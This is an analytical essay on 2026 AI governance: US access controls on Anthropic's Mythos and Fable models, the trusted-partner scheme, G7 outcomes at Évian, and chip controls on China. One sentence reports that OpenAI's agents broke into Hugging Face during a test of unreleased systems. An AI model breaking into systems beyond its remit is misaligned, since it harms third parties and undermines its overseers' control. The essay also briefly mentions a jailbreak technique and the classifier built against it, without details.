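A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". Officials measure the model's hacking abilities with classified tests, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether it passes a classified threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before anyone else outside the company gets the model. The developer and the government also choose "trusted partners" to receive it before the public does, so that the partners can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

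All of this is voluntary. The order attributes America's lead in AI partly to its refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", and it says that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence for releasing one. The 30 days were a concession to companies, which had lobbied against an earlier version that reportedly gave the government 90. Up to this point the order fits a policy of light regulation fairly well, since it asks only a handful of laboratories to show the government their most dangerous products shortly before release.

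The licence requirement that the Commerce Department imposed on Anthropic ten days later fits the order much less well, and the Center for American Progress calls it a "stark contradiction" of the order. That is true of the policy, but the two are probably legally compatible. The order's licensing clause limits only what its own section authorises, and a later clause preserves departments' existing powers under other laws, which would include export controls. Laboratories that read the order as a promise against licensing had missed this. The order also creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a company or foreign customer could not have sued over a broken promise anyway.

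The order does not mention allies. It calls for agencies to help "rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities" get cybersecurity tools, including frontier models where appropriate. It also sets up a clearinghouse under the Treasury to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of repairs. A flaw found in widely used software might well get fixed in Germany too, but the order does not require anyone to warn Germany about it.

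### The trusted partners scheme

At the opening dinner in Évian on Monday 15 June, representatives of several countries spoke on the sidelines to American officials, mainly Lutnick, about extending the idea of trusted partners to other countries. The Financial Times reported the talks first, and three diplomatic sources then described them to Reuters. One source said the partners "could be countries or companies". They would use restricted American models to strengthen their defences against cyberattacks by rivals such as China. Macron said on the day of the lunch that he expected progress on access within weeks, Stargardter reported.

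If countries could be partners, the Netherlands could decide for itself which Dutch water companies needed Mythos, and Washington would have to trust its judgment. If only companies could be partners, each water company would need a place on an American list, and the Dutch government would have no formal say. Partnership with countries is much closer to the international cooperation on access that Amodei reportedly described at the lunch. But after its quarrel with Anthropic over the South Korean company in Glasswing, the administration had reason to prefer partnership with companies, because vetting them one by one would let it keep out any it suspected.

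Either version would have restored some of the access that allies had just lost. Before the order, Anthropic had given Mythos to organisations in more than 15 countries, including operators of hospitals, power grids and water systems.

### How the restrictions ended

Lutnick lifted the controls on Anthropic in two steps. On Friday 26 June, nine days after the lunch, he wrote to Tom Brown, the company's chief compute officer, that "certain trusted partners" could have Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), which quotes the letter, reports that it covered more than 100 American companies and government agencies. Foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic could use the model too, but foreign organizations, such as a French hospital, still could not. The letter did not mention Fable 5, and Semafor reported that foreign governments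 and companies still did not know when they would get either model.

On 30 June Lutnick removed the controls entirely, 18 days after imposing them.

| Date | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Customers worldwide | Glasswing partners, some of them foreign |
| 12 June | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 June | Nobody | More than 100 American organisations |
| 1 July | Customers worldwide | Approved American organisations, with talks on the others continuing |

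Anthropic made most of the known concessions. It trained a new classifier that blocks over 99% of attempts to use the technique Amazon had found, but also raises more false alarms when customers do ordinary programming. It promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It also promised to work on a voluntary industry standard. People who spoke to Bloomberg said the talks went more smoothly because Amodei mostly stayed out of them (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*).

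In return, Anthropic got its models back, but with no known guarantee of keeping them. Axios noted that the Commerce Department retained the power to withdraw access again. Anthropic asked for rules "codified in strong regulation" and a lasting, transparent process, which suggests it did not think such a process existed yet.

Anthropic says that researchers at the Commerce Department's CAISI examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the department's own testers thought well of the safeguards on the model it had restricted, which casts doubt on how the government made its decision. Lutnick could perhaps have avoided the shutdown by asking the testers first, though CAISI has not given its own account and may have had reservations that Anthropic left out.

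OpenAI faced a milder version of the same thing. It launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June for a small group of partners whose names it had given the government, and Altman called the limited launch "bad news". The administration cleared a broad release on 8 July. American customers had to wait too, and an ally can accept a shared delay more easily than a ban on foreigners.

The EU was still waiting for access to Mythos. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 1 July that the Commission looked forward to "intensifying" its discussions with Anthropic and could use OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime. Anthropic's plan to add 150 organisations in over 15 countries to Glasswing had been revived, but it now depended on coordination with the US government.

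### What became of the trusted partners

Anthropic and OpenAI had chosen who got their most powerful cybersecurity models, Anthropic through Glasswing and OpenAI through a similar programme called Daybreak. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, relays a CNBC report that by mid-July both companies' lists of recipients needed US government approval, through a programme named Gold Eagle.

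The White House disputed part of this. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that an official told CNBC the government does not approve private companies' AI releases. But less than three weeks earlier, Lutnick had written that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". The official may have meant that no law requires approval, and the June order does not require it. Still, a laboratory that had watched Anthropic lose its two newest models for refusing to withdraw them voluntarily would have thought hard before turning down a request.

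The details the June order called for were ready by the beginning of August, but the White House decided not to publish them. "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them," an official said in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Allied governments had been waiting for the result. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), it was unclear whether any of them could qualify as a trusted partner.

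The known details of the framework come from anonymous sources briefed on the White House's 4 August meetings with companies. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk, but it doesn't define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". It excludes models with public weights. During the 30-day review, which officials from several agencies conduct together, the company must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log everyone who uses it.

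There are sensible reasons to keep the hacking tests secret, but they do not apply to the criteria for becoming a partner. An attacker would learn very little from the criteria, and an ally cannot try to meet them without seeing them.

By September, the scheme was being publicly described as a programme for companies. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* calls membership one of the hottest tickets in corporate America. In October the framework was still unpublished, and it was unclear whether it allowed laboratories to share models with foreign governments, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026). Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress critique, so the two sources are not independent. Four months after the dinner with Lutnick, no G7 government had a published route to becoming a trusted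 partner, although the unpublished text may contain terms for allies and Washington may have made private arrangements with some of them.

### The British tests

Inexperience could excuse much of the June episode. The government faced a new kind of danger with no procedure for it, and it reversed itself within three weeks. If inexperience were the whole explanation, the government should have become more predictable once it had a framework.

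In September, however, the administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK's AI Security Institute before release. It wanted American officials to review them first "because they're American companies" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The institute had tested Fable 5's safeguards before the model's release in June, and Britain is one of America's closest intelligence partners. If Britain could not count on early access, Italy and Japan had little reason to expect it.

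Any government might reasonably want to be the first to see a dangerous product made by its own companies, and a week's delay would do the British testers little harm. A request to withhold a model until release is more serious, because testers then can't find problems in time for the company to fix them. It would also have undermined every plan described at Évian, since Altman's forum, Macron's platform and von der Leyen's network of evaluators all need testers in different countries to compare results.

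The administration then dropped the request. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give the British early access without getting into trouble with Washington, and The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) describes this as a softer stance on international safety work. This is the best evidence in the allies' favour, because it shows that the administration could move towards cooperation. But a testing institute needs to know months ahead which models it will receive, to hire specialists and prepare experiments, and it cannot easily plan around a partner whose policy reverses within weeks.

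### Following a leader one does not trust

Cameron Kerry was acting US commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked documents about American surveillance of foreigners' emails. In *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* (2026), Kerry recalls that President Obama reassured Americans that the programme did not apply to US citizens, which alarmed everybody else. The government later declassified many documents and added safeguards for foreigners. Distrust persisted despite these changes, and the EU's highest court has twice struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States.

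Kerry expects the Anthropic order to do similar damage, partly because it also divided people by nationality. The administration's own strategy was to spread American AI and standards around the world. He counts 46 countries that were already putting public money into about 135 of their own AI projects. The comparison is imperfect because the surveillance was secret and went on for years, while the shutdown was public and lasted less than three weeks. But a business choosing a supplier may worry more about the shutdown, because the surveillance did not stop anyone's software from working.

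Despite their distrust, allies still followed Washington on other matters. In late June, while the controls on Fable 5 were still in force, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure supplies of chips and critical minerals. According to Kerry, it had brought together 24 governments. A.J. Bhadelia, who handles government affairs at Cohere, told Axios that governments had decided to join Pax Silica, work with American technology where they could and "build around what we can't".

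This suggests that the United States could lead a coalition in the near future even if its partners did not trust it, because they need what it has. They would probably follow it on matters where a broken promise would do them little harm, such as testing methods, and keep alternatives where it would do them serious harm, such as access to the models. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, wanted partners to help design the controls so that they would apply similar standards, "rather than having something that gets imposed".

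It is harder to judge whether Washington would keep a formal commitment on access, because it had not made one. The order of 12 June broke no agreement with Canada or France. A promise in an executive order would be weak, since a president can revoke it alone, and Trump's own order shows how easily the government can use an existing power to get around such a promise. A law would be more dependable. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let presidents restrict a dangerous model temporarily, but with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Those limits would mainly protect American companies from their own government, but they would also help foreign customers, because a court that made the Commerce Department justify a shutdown to Anthropic would protect everyone who used the model.

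## Whether to leave China out

Allies could accept American leadership and still disagree about China. According to one participant's notes, which POLITICO saw, China came up several times at the lunch. People there feared it was becoming a serious competitor, partly because it has the energy supply to build the most powerful models.

Leaving China out could mean anything from refusing to sell it chips to refusing to discuss safety with it. Amodei's reported proposal was about trade, but accounts of it differ. The Next Web describes trade in chips and critical components that excludes China, while Quartz describes coordinated limits on chip exports, which could still allow sales of weaker chips.

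### The goods and the countries that control them

No country makes an advanced AI chip alone. Typically an American company such as Nvidia designs it, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures it with machines from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States. The chip also needs stacks of very fast memory, most of which comes from South Korea. An embargo has to cover all these steps, because a Chinese company that cannot buy the chip may try to buy the machines that make it.

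| Goods | Main suppliers | Position of Chinese buyers in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | United States (Nvidia, AMD) | US licence needed; the best chips off limits |
| Manufacture of advanced chips | Taiwan (TSMC) | US rules bar TSMC from making advanced AI chips for them |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea (SK Hynix, Samsung), United States (Micron) | US controls since December 2024 |
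| Machines that print circuits on silicon | Netherlands (ASML), Japan | Dutch or Japanese licence needed for advanced models; no sales of ASML's best |
| Machines for etching, coating and inspection | United States, Japan | Licence needed for advanced equipment |

Even a unanimous G7 could not have closed the supply chain by itself, because Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands are not members. South Korea's president attended the lunch as a guest, but Taiwan had no seat, and EU leaders could not promise Dutch export licences because the Dutch government grants them.

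The United States began restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022. It also claims authority over many foreign goods made with American technology, which lets it restrict what TSMC makes. Japan and the Netherlands added their own licence requirements for chipmaking machines in 2023.

Washington later loosened its controls on chips. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful chip but not its best, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began judging licence applications for chips of that class case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. So when Amodei called for a trade bloc without China five months later, he was asking Trump to change course and the allies to join in.

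Of the two bills he supported, OVERWATCH would let Congress block sales of advanced chips to China, much as it can block arms sales. MATCH would press allies to align their controls on chipmaking equipment with America's, so that a Dutch or Japanese company could not sell or service a machine that an American competitor had to withhold.

China can also retaliate. It refines most of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets, motors and some chipmaking equipment. In October 2025 it announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export many goods containing even small amounts of them, then suspended the plan after Trump and Xi Jinping reached a truce. At Évian the G7 pledged to break China's hold on rare earths, Fortune reported, but new mines and refineries take years to build. Until they are running, governments that cut China off from chips would risk rare earth shortages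 for their own carmakers and arms manufacturers.

### The case for exclusion

Amodei wants to exclude China mainly because he fears an autocracy getting very powerful AI first. China has engineers, data and plenty of electricity, but not enough advanced chips. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, according to which the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. Selling China chips would help it close that gap.

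In his January essay, Amodei also argued for exclusion on safety grounds. If chip controls delay China by a few years, democracies can use part of their lead to build AI more carefully. Without a lead, a laboratory that pauses to fix a dangerous model may fall behind a Chinese competitor, and governments will hesitate to make it pause. An embargo might therefore make strict rules at home easier to accept.

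Amodei dismissed the usual argument for selling chips to China, that it spreads American technology and keeps customers dependent on it. He compared the sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that an American company had made the casings. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called export controls a failure in May 2025, saying they had encouraged Chinese companies to develop their own chips. Both men have a commercial interest in the question, since Huang wants to sell chips and Amodei competes with Chinese laboratories.

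Others at Évian supported the general aim. Riparbelli told POLITICO it was important that the G7 and its allies "don't let autocratic countries take the winning position", and Macron also wanted to keep frontier models away from authoritarian governments. The G7 Research Group judged that all the G7 leaders, including Trump, wanted to stop China from winning. But leaders can want that without accepting an embargo, and nobody has reported that any of them agreed to one at the lunch.

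The argument also depends on the United States and China racing toward the same goal. Gregory Kulacki of the Union of Concerned Scientists disputes this in *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* (2025), describing the contest for superintelligence as a story told by American technology executives and their supporters in government. Participants at a July meeting summarised by Tanner and colleagues partly supported his view. They thought Chinese policy concentrated on spreading AI through the economy, as it had with earlier information technologies. But they also thought Chinese companies talked about superintelligence much as American ones did, and a company could build it even if its government's strategy had a different aim.

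Chip controls have certainly held Chinese laboratories back somewhat. The Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) concludes that the limits on computing power are real but that the Chinese industry is adapting to them. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese commentators expected Washington to tighten its controls further and thought this would backfire. If they are right, an embargo would give democracies a temporary lead but leave China with a complete chip industry. Amodei could accept that outcome because he expects the decisive years to come before China has built that industry.

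### Models that anyone can download

In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a powerful model that alarmed American policymakers. Moonshot and several other Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights. By December the best models with public weights were Chinese, and they trailed the leading American models by some months.

If the coalition required every frontier model to pass a hacking test before being sold in a member country, a Chinese laboratory could still publish the weights of a model that would fail. The coalition could stop a bank in Milan from buying the model and perhaps stop American cloud companies from offering it, but a criminal could download the weights, rent a few servers and attack the bank. Hassabis wanted to test models with public weights too, but a test can only deter developers that want access to the market. Washington's August framework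 left out models with public weights.

The Chinese government, however, can tell a Chinese laboratory not to publish. This is the best practical reason for including China in talks on safety, and there are signs that Beijing is moving towards such restrictions. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments from July, expected more testing before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies can publish. She added that training frontier models is expensive, which tempts companies to keep the weights private and charge for access. In the same collection, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies noted media reports of possible restrictions on access to Chinese models. She could not tell whether the motive was safety or a fear of losing know-how to foreigners.

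Xi recommitted China to open-source AI that month. Schaefer thinks Xi sees a chance to make other countries depend on Chinese technology while cheap American alternatives are scarce. Promising to withhold dangerous weights would undercut that strategy, so the coalition would probably have to offer China something in return. Chips would be the obvious offer, but Amodei wants to keep them from China.

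American AI can also pose risks to China. In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where laboratories from many countries share models, during a test of unreleased systems. Chinese developers needed to know how that had happened as much as European ones did. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group told DigiChina that safety was one of the few subjects on which Washington and Beijing might come to want the same thing. She added that China still placed only modest requirements on the underlying models, and that it was unclear whether its leaders would act on their words.

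These arguments support talking to China but do little to show that anyone should sell it chips. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on nuclear weapons while refusing to sell each other the parts. Someone who accepts Amodei's embargo can still want Chinese officials to take part when governments discuss dangerous models, although the embargo may make Beijing less willing to attend.

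### China's rival organisation

China had begun building its own institution before the G7 met. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation in July 2025, and Xi promoted it that autumn at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, whose leaders' session the United States skipped. The Évian proposal therefore did not prompt China's effort, but a coalition limited to democracies could make the Chinese organisation more attractive to the countries left out.

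On the day of the lunch, Chinese officials were already addressing developing countries. They mentioned cooperation through the BRICS group of emerging economies and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, support for UN leadership on AI, and help with technology and training, according to The Next Web (2026). The article contrasts this with the G7's trusted partners scheme, on which nobody had consulted the Global South.

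China held its World AI Conference in Shanghai from 17 to 20 July. Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish the new organisation. The Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) dates the signing to 16 July. In his speech on 17 July, Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards and said AI must remain under human control. Arcesati wrote that this was his first known warning specifically about losing control of AI. The Chinese government also issued an action plan with eight areas of cooperation, including computing, open systems and the governance of security.

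The organisation may turn out to have little substance. At the July meeting that Tanner and colleagues describe, speakers noted that no Western country and few African ones had joined, and said it was more about appearances than clear commitments. They thought China had so far helped other countries more by publishing models than through diplomacy. Schaefer wanted to see a broader range of members before she believed the organisation was making progress, though she found the offer more attractive than most of China's earlier ones. Developing countries cannot easily afford the best American models and may not want to follow rules they had no part in writing.

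Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, doubted that China would keep its promises of equality. Xi said AI should not erode the cultural uniqueness of other nations, but she found it hard to imagine Beijing supporting Taiwan's effort to build a language model on Taiwanese data.

The American side already had Pax Silica, the group for chip and mineral supplies. The Netherlands joined in June, and Taiwan endorsed the group's principles in a separate statement, so Pax Silica includes one of the suppliers missing from the G7 and works with another. Its founding declaration is non-binding. Several people at the July meeting asked what it could offer without a public plan, and many of its members mainly wanted reassurance about access to American models. Some also feared that Pax Silica and the Chinese organisation would split the discussion of AI governance into two camps.

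Several companies were turning to Chinese models where American ones were too expensive or hard to get, or were mixing the two. If the two countries' standards were incompatible, a business in Nairobi that uses a Chinese model for its accounts and an American one for programming would have to pay for two sets of tests. Incompatible standards could also be dangerous, because Chinese and American AI agents that follow different rules for identifying themselves may fail to recognise each other's requests as automated.

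### Carney in Shenzhen

On 17 November, five months after reportedly accepting American leadership, Carney met Xi in Shenzhen before the APEC summit there, and they announced a partnership on AI. According to EconoTimes, which cites Canada's account of the meeting, the two leaders supported safe and responsible development through international cooperation and would work together more closely on global AI governance. The partnership does not create a body or set a timetable.

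Carney went further with reporters the next day, saying, "The absence of any global governance around AI is an enormous risk" (The Canadian Press, *Carney tells Pacific Rim businesses that China’s growth a model for Canada*, 2026). He had shared with Xi his views on "a model for how this governance can be developed". He suggested starting with ways to monitor AI and share lessons from incidents, though reports do not say who would organise this.

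Carney had previously put AI, critical minerals and defence off limits to Chinese investment in Canada. He seems to have wanted China to take part in global rule-making but not to own Canadian AI companies. This would fit his comparison of Altman's forum with the Financial Stability Board, where China has had a seat since 2009. It would also fit a chip embargo, since nobody has reported that he offered Xi any chips. But it does not fit a coalition that excludes China from discussions about standards, and Canada evidently did not feel bound to one.

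The meeting is weaker evidence of Canada's priorities. Much of it concerned trade, and Canada eased restrictions on Chinese steel and aluminium in return for better access for its pork and other farm products. Both governments could easily add a paragraph on AI. Carney was also trying to reduce Canada's dependence on the United States, so he had reason to show he had other partners.

In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, while Xi asked for US-China coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In the Chinese foreign ministry's account, Trump also called for cooperation on "super intelligence", but the account describes no agreed safety mechanism.

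Washington was also engaging with China on AI safety. CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), a Tsinghua University publication, records that Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May, a month before Évian, to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. In September the American and Chinese ministers both joined a G20 statement on emerging technologies. Canada was therefore openly engaging with China while the coalition's proposed leader was doing so too, though Carney wanted global governance and Trump did not.

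### Evidence that would settle the question

The lag between the best closed models and the best models with public weights determines how long defenders have to repair their systems before criminals can download similar abilities. If a Chinese laboratory released the weights of a model as good at hacking as Mythos six months after Anthropic announced it, a coalition that controlled access perfectly would have given its hospitals and banks six months to make repairs. That could be enough for a large bank but not for a small hospital with old equipment.

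A gap of months can also be less reassuring than it sounds. The UN panel estimated that AI agents' capacity for software tasks doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, a model six months behind would have about 35% to 55% of the leading model's capacity, which may be enough to attack poorly defended systems. Researchers would need to measure the gap separately for hacking and biology, because a laboratory that is close behind in ordinary programming can be far behind in more dangerous areas.

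The gap is weaker evidence of whether chip controls work. Chinese laboratories may keep up because they have found ways to use fewer chips, or because they train their models on answers from American ones. If copying is the main reason, Chinese models should fall further behind on abilities that American companies keep from the public, such as those of Mythos. If they keep pace there too, restricting access to American models will not hold them back for long. Amodei's case would look stronger if China's position improved noticeably once its laboratories had large numbers of H200s.

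Carney's proposal would take little effort to try. After an incident, a laboratory could report what its system did, which tools it had and how someone stopped it, without describing the model's design. Governments could then check whether warnings arrived in time and whether anyone used them to fix problems. People at the July meeting suggested narrow subjects for US-Chinese cooperation, including responses to incidents involving open-weight models and reports of risks to the financial system.

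Sharing everything with China would carry a serious security risk. Since 2021 Chinese law has required companies to report flaws in their software products to the government within two days of learning of them, and Microsoft has linked this to greater use of unknown flaws by Chinese state hackers. A report that an AI model has found an unrepaired flaw in hospital software could therefore help an attacker. Governments could wait to share the flaw until a repair exists, but immediately share lessons about AI systems that escape control. If China sent useful reports under this arrangement, the case for leaving it out of safety work would become very weak. If it only collected other countries' reports, Amodei's supporters would have good grounds for ending the exchange.

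## Why the summit produced no binding rules

The leaders adopted a one-paragraph text on frontier models at Évian. It appears in the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), dated 17 June, which is mostly about energy, supply chains and trade imbalances. Three of the guest countries, Egypt, Kenya and South Korea, also supported the statement.

### The paragraph on AI

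The leaders asked finance ministers and central bank governors to "further discuss" AI's opportunities and risks with financial supervisors, financial institutions and technology companies, and to consider its effects on productivity and labour markets. They asked the G7's cyber expert group, which advises finance ministries and central banks, to share more information and identify best practices "as appropriate". They also encouraged cybersecurity agencies to talk more within existing G7 groups.

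Some press reports made the leaders' request for further discussion sound firmer. iTnews wrote that the leaders would "task" officials with "assessing" what frontier models could do to financial stability, productivity and jobs. An assessment normally produces a document that others can ask to see, but officials can fulfil a request for discussion by holding a meeting. The leaders asked for no report on AI and set no deadline. They gave most of the work to officials who oversee banks and have no say over whether a laboratory releases a model.

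| What the executives reportedly asked for | Closest match in the leaders' statement |
|---|---|
| Structured access to frontier models (Amodei) | None |
| Trade in chips and critical components without China (Amodei) | Talks on supply chains for "critical technologies" and on "technology leakage", with no mention of chips or China |
| Cooperation against AI-enabled cyberattacks (Amodei) | More information sharing, best practices and dialogue between agencies |
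| Cooperation on bioterrorism and intelligence (Amodei) | None |
| A US-led standards body (Hassabis) | None |
| Globally accepted standards for testing (Altman) | None |
| Expert and impartial analysis of capabilities and risks (Altman) | Finance ministers and central bankers to "further discuss" the risks |
| A venue for cooperation among nations (Altman) | Existing G7 groups |

Cybersecurity was the only subject on which the leaders came close to what an executive wanted. They might well have done so without the lunch, since a G7 cybersecurity working group was already studying AI that year.

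The leaders did endorse "common standards" for assessing AI models in a different document, their call for a safer digital space for minors. Bitter presents this as an agreement about AI models in general. The full sentence, published by the Prime Minister of Canada, gives the purpose as "to objectively evaluate impact on minors' safety". The leaders agreed on the value of common methods for testing whether a chatbot harms children, but those methods would not show whether a model can hack into a bank.

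### A lunch with nothing to sign

The Next Web reports that multiple accounts, which it does not name, described the lunch as a conversation rather than a negotiation. The timing supports that description, since the lunch took place on the last day and officials had been working on the summit's nine statements for months. At his closing press conference, Macron thanked the sherpas and ministries who had negotiated the statements.

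The executives probably spoke too late to influence the AI paragraph, which looks like a set of instructions for finance ministries and does not address anything Hassabis or Altman proposed.

But lateness can't be the whole explanation, because Hassabis had been describing his plan to officials for months and Mythos had been alarming governments since April. If all seven governments had wanted a statement on testing frontier models, their officials could have drafted one in the spring and let the executives comment on it at the lunch.

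### What the G7 can do without making law

The G7 works by consensus and cannot legislate, which is enough to explain why the summit produced nothing legally binding. The G7 had never produced enforceable rules on AI under any president.

The G7 had come closest to binding AI rules with the Hiroshima AI Process, which its leaders started in May 2023 under Japan's presidency. That October, the G7 published a code of conduct for companies developing advanced AI. On the same day, President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the US government. The G7's code was voluntary even though his administration was willing to impose requirements on these companies at home. The G7 had no binding AI rules before Trump returned to office, so his administration's preference for light regulation cannot be the reason it has none.

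The code contains 11 actions, such as assessing risks and sharing information about incidents. At first there was no standard way to check whether companies were following it. The G7 and the OECD, a policy organisation of mostly wealthy countries, drafted a questionnaire and tested it on 20 organisations from ten countries in the summer of 2024, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process*. The final version opened in February 2025. The OECD publishes each company's answers, so anyone can compare them with a competitor's. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies that promised to take part. But the OECD stressed that appearing on its list was not an endorsement or certification, as CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* notes, so a company could be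 listed without using the safeguards it described.

The first round brought in 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline by the American research group CAIDP, also lists 25 organisations for 4 May 2026, fifteen months after the launch. Later that month the G7's digital ministers nevertheless praised "significantly broader private sector engagement" in the scheme. They may have meant a new, simpler version that the OECD (2026) had designed to attract smaller companies.

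The G7 can do much more than this without passing laws. According to Macron, the leaders at Évian agreed on 195 projects for critical minerals, representing €64 billion in joint investment, and on more than €1 billion in emergency aid against Ebola. No court could make them pay, but they named sums, so anyone can check later whether the money arrived. They could have made similarly checkable promises about AI, such as funding a joint testing team or publishing a common hacking test by a certain date. The G7's lack of legal power explains why there was no AI treaty, but not why the leaders promised so little.

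### The American objection

The best-documented reason the summit produced no binding rules is the US government's opposition to international rules. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said at the New Delhi summit in February, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). He argued that rules should be local because people's needs differ, and that policies built around speculative risks protect established companies and shut poorer countries out of the AI economy. He also feared that governments would use safety as a pretext for "tyrannical control".

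Kratsios said the United States wanted to work with other countries' technology "rather than imposing global standards". Four months later, Hassabis asked the same government to lead a standards body, and he hoped its work would become the basis of international standards. But Kratsios had also announced an industry-led initiative for standards on AI agents, so he objected mainly to international bureaucracies. A body like the one Hassabis described in July, funded by American companies, would have suited Kratsios better than Altman's forum of nations.

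Trump was also cautious about AI rules, and in May he called off the signing of an earlier version of his executive order on frontier models. He told reporters that he did not want to do anything that might endanger America's lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order*.

American objections had already weakened one G7 text that spring. The digital ministers met in Paris on 29 May, after months of negotiation, and the main dispute was over AI's use of energy. The French minister, Anne Le Hénanff, conceded that expecting "very precise, robust actions" from Washington would be asking a lot, according to CP24's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact* (2026). Agence Europe's *G7 agrees to protect minors online* also attributes the weaker wording on data centres to American reservations. In the copy of the declaration on a Japanese government website,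 the passage on energy contains two stray closing brackets. These may be left over from the dispute, since negotiators usually put disputed words in square brackets.

The G7 ministers recognised that criminals could misuse AI models for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological and radiological weapons. They promised a "pro-innovation approach" to these risks. No public record shows who asked for that phrase, though it sounds American. The ministers also agreed to start discussions with the OECD and an international network of AI testing institutes on making countries' risk assessments easier to compare. If British testers called a model's hacking skills "high" and Japanese testers called them "moderate", the discussions could establish whether the testers disagreed about the model or only used the words differently. Though modest, this work was closer to Altman's testing standards than anything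 the leaders adopted less than three weeks later.

The ministers' declaration was meant to prepare for Évian, where the leaders welcomed its principles for protecting children online and asked ministers to assess progress by the end of the year. They did nothing similar for the discussions on risk assessment. Both subjects came from the same meeting and needed the same consensus, so the consensus rule alone cannot explain the difference. The United States was probably willing to agree on child protection but not on risk assessment. According to Chatham House's *Macron’s Evian summit shows the limits Trump places on the G7* (2026), France built the agenda to avoid subjects, including broad digital governance, on which the United States would not engage or would take a position the others could not accept. France has not confirmed this outside expert's judgment, but it is consistent with both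 Kratsios's speech and the May negotiations.

Chatham House suggests that France could have avoided an American veto by publishing separate declarations with the guest countries and every G7 member except the United States. That would have risked angering Trump, whom Macron had worked hard to keep involved. Any AI standards they announced would also have lacked the participation of the country where most frontier laboratories are based.

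The US government refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025 but endorsed the one from New Delhi a year later. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) concludes that the United States may accept voluntary cooperation while opposing formal global governance. The government had also given Anthropic a binding order five days before the lunch, so it did not object to binding orders as such. Its conduct suggests that it wanted to keep the power to restrict American companies for itself.

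### Anthropic and the authorship of standards

The dispute over Anthropic is a weaker explanation. It was unresolved, and the Associated Press story in Newsday describes it as overshadowing the discussion, but the ministers had settled on their cautious language two weeks before the shutdown. Scott (2026), in *G7 Summit Set to Kick Off Amidst Allies' Widening Rift*, predicted on 12 June that France would paper over the allies' differences and that any references to AI governance would be watered down. The article does not mention the order against Anthropic. The leaders' text on standards would probably have been just as thin if Fable 5 had stayed online all week.

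The dispute may have mattered more for access, because the US government could hardly promise its allies a model while still negotiating over it with the company that made it. Nobody has reported that this prevented an agreed text, and the shutdown could also have helped produce one. Kirton, writing the day before the lunch, thought the shutdown had forced every leader to reconsider what they wanted from AI rules. He expected American interests to converge on a common approach, because the companies did not want to follow eight different sets of national rules, and neither they nor the administration wanted fifty sets of state rules.

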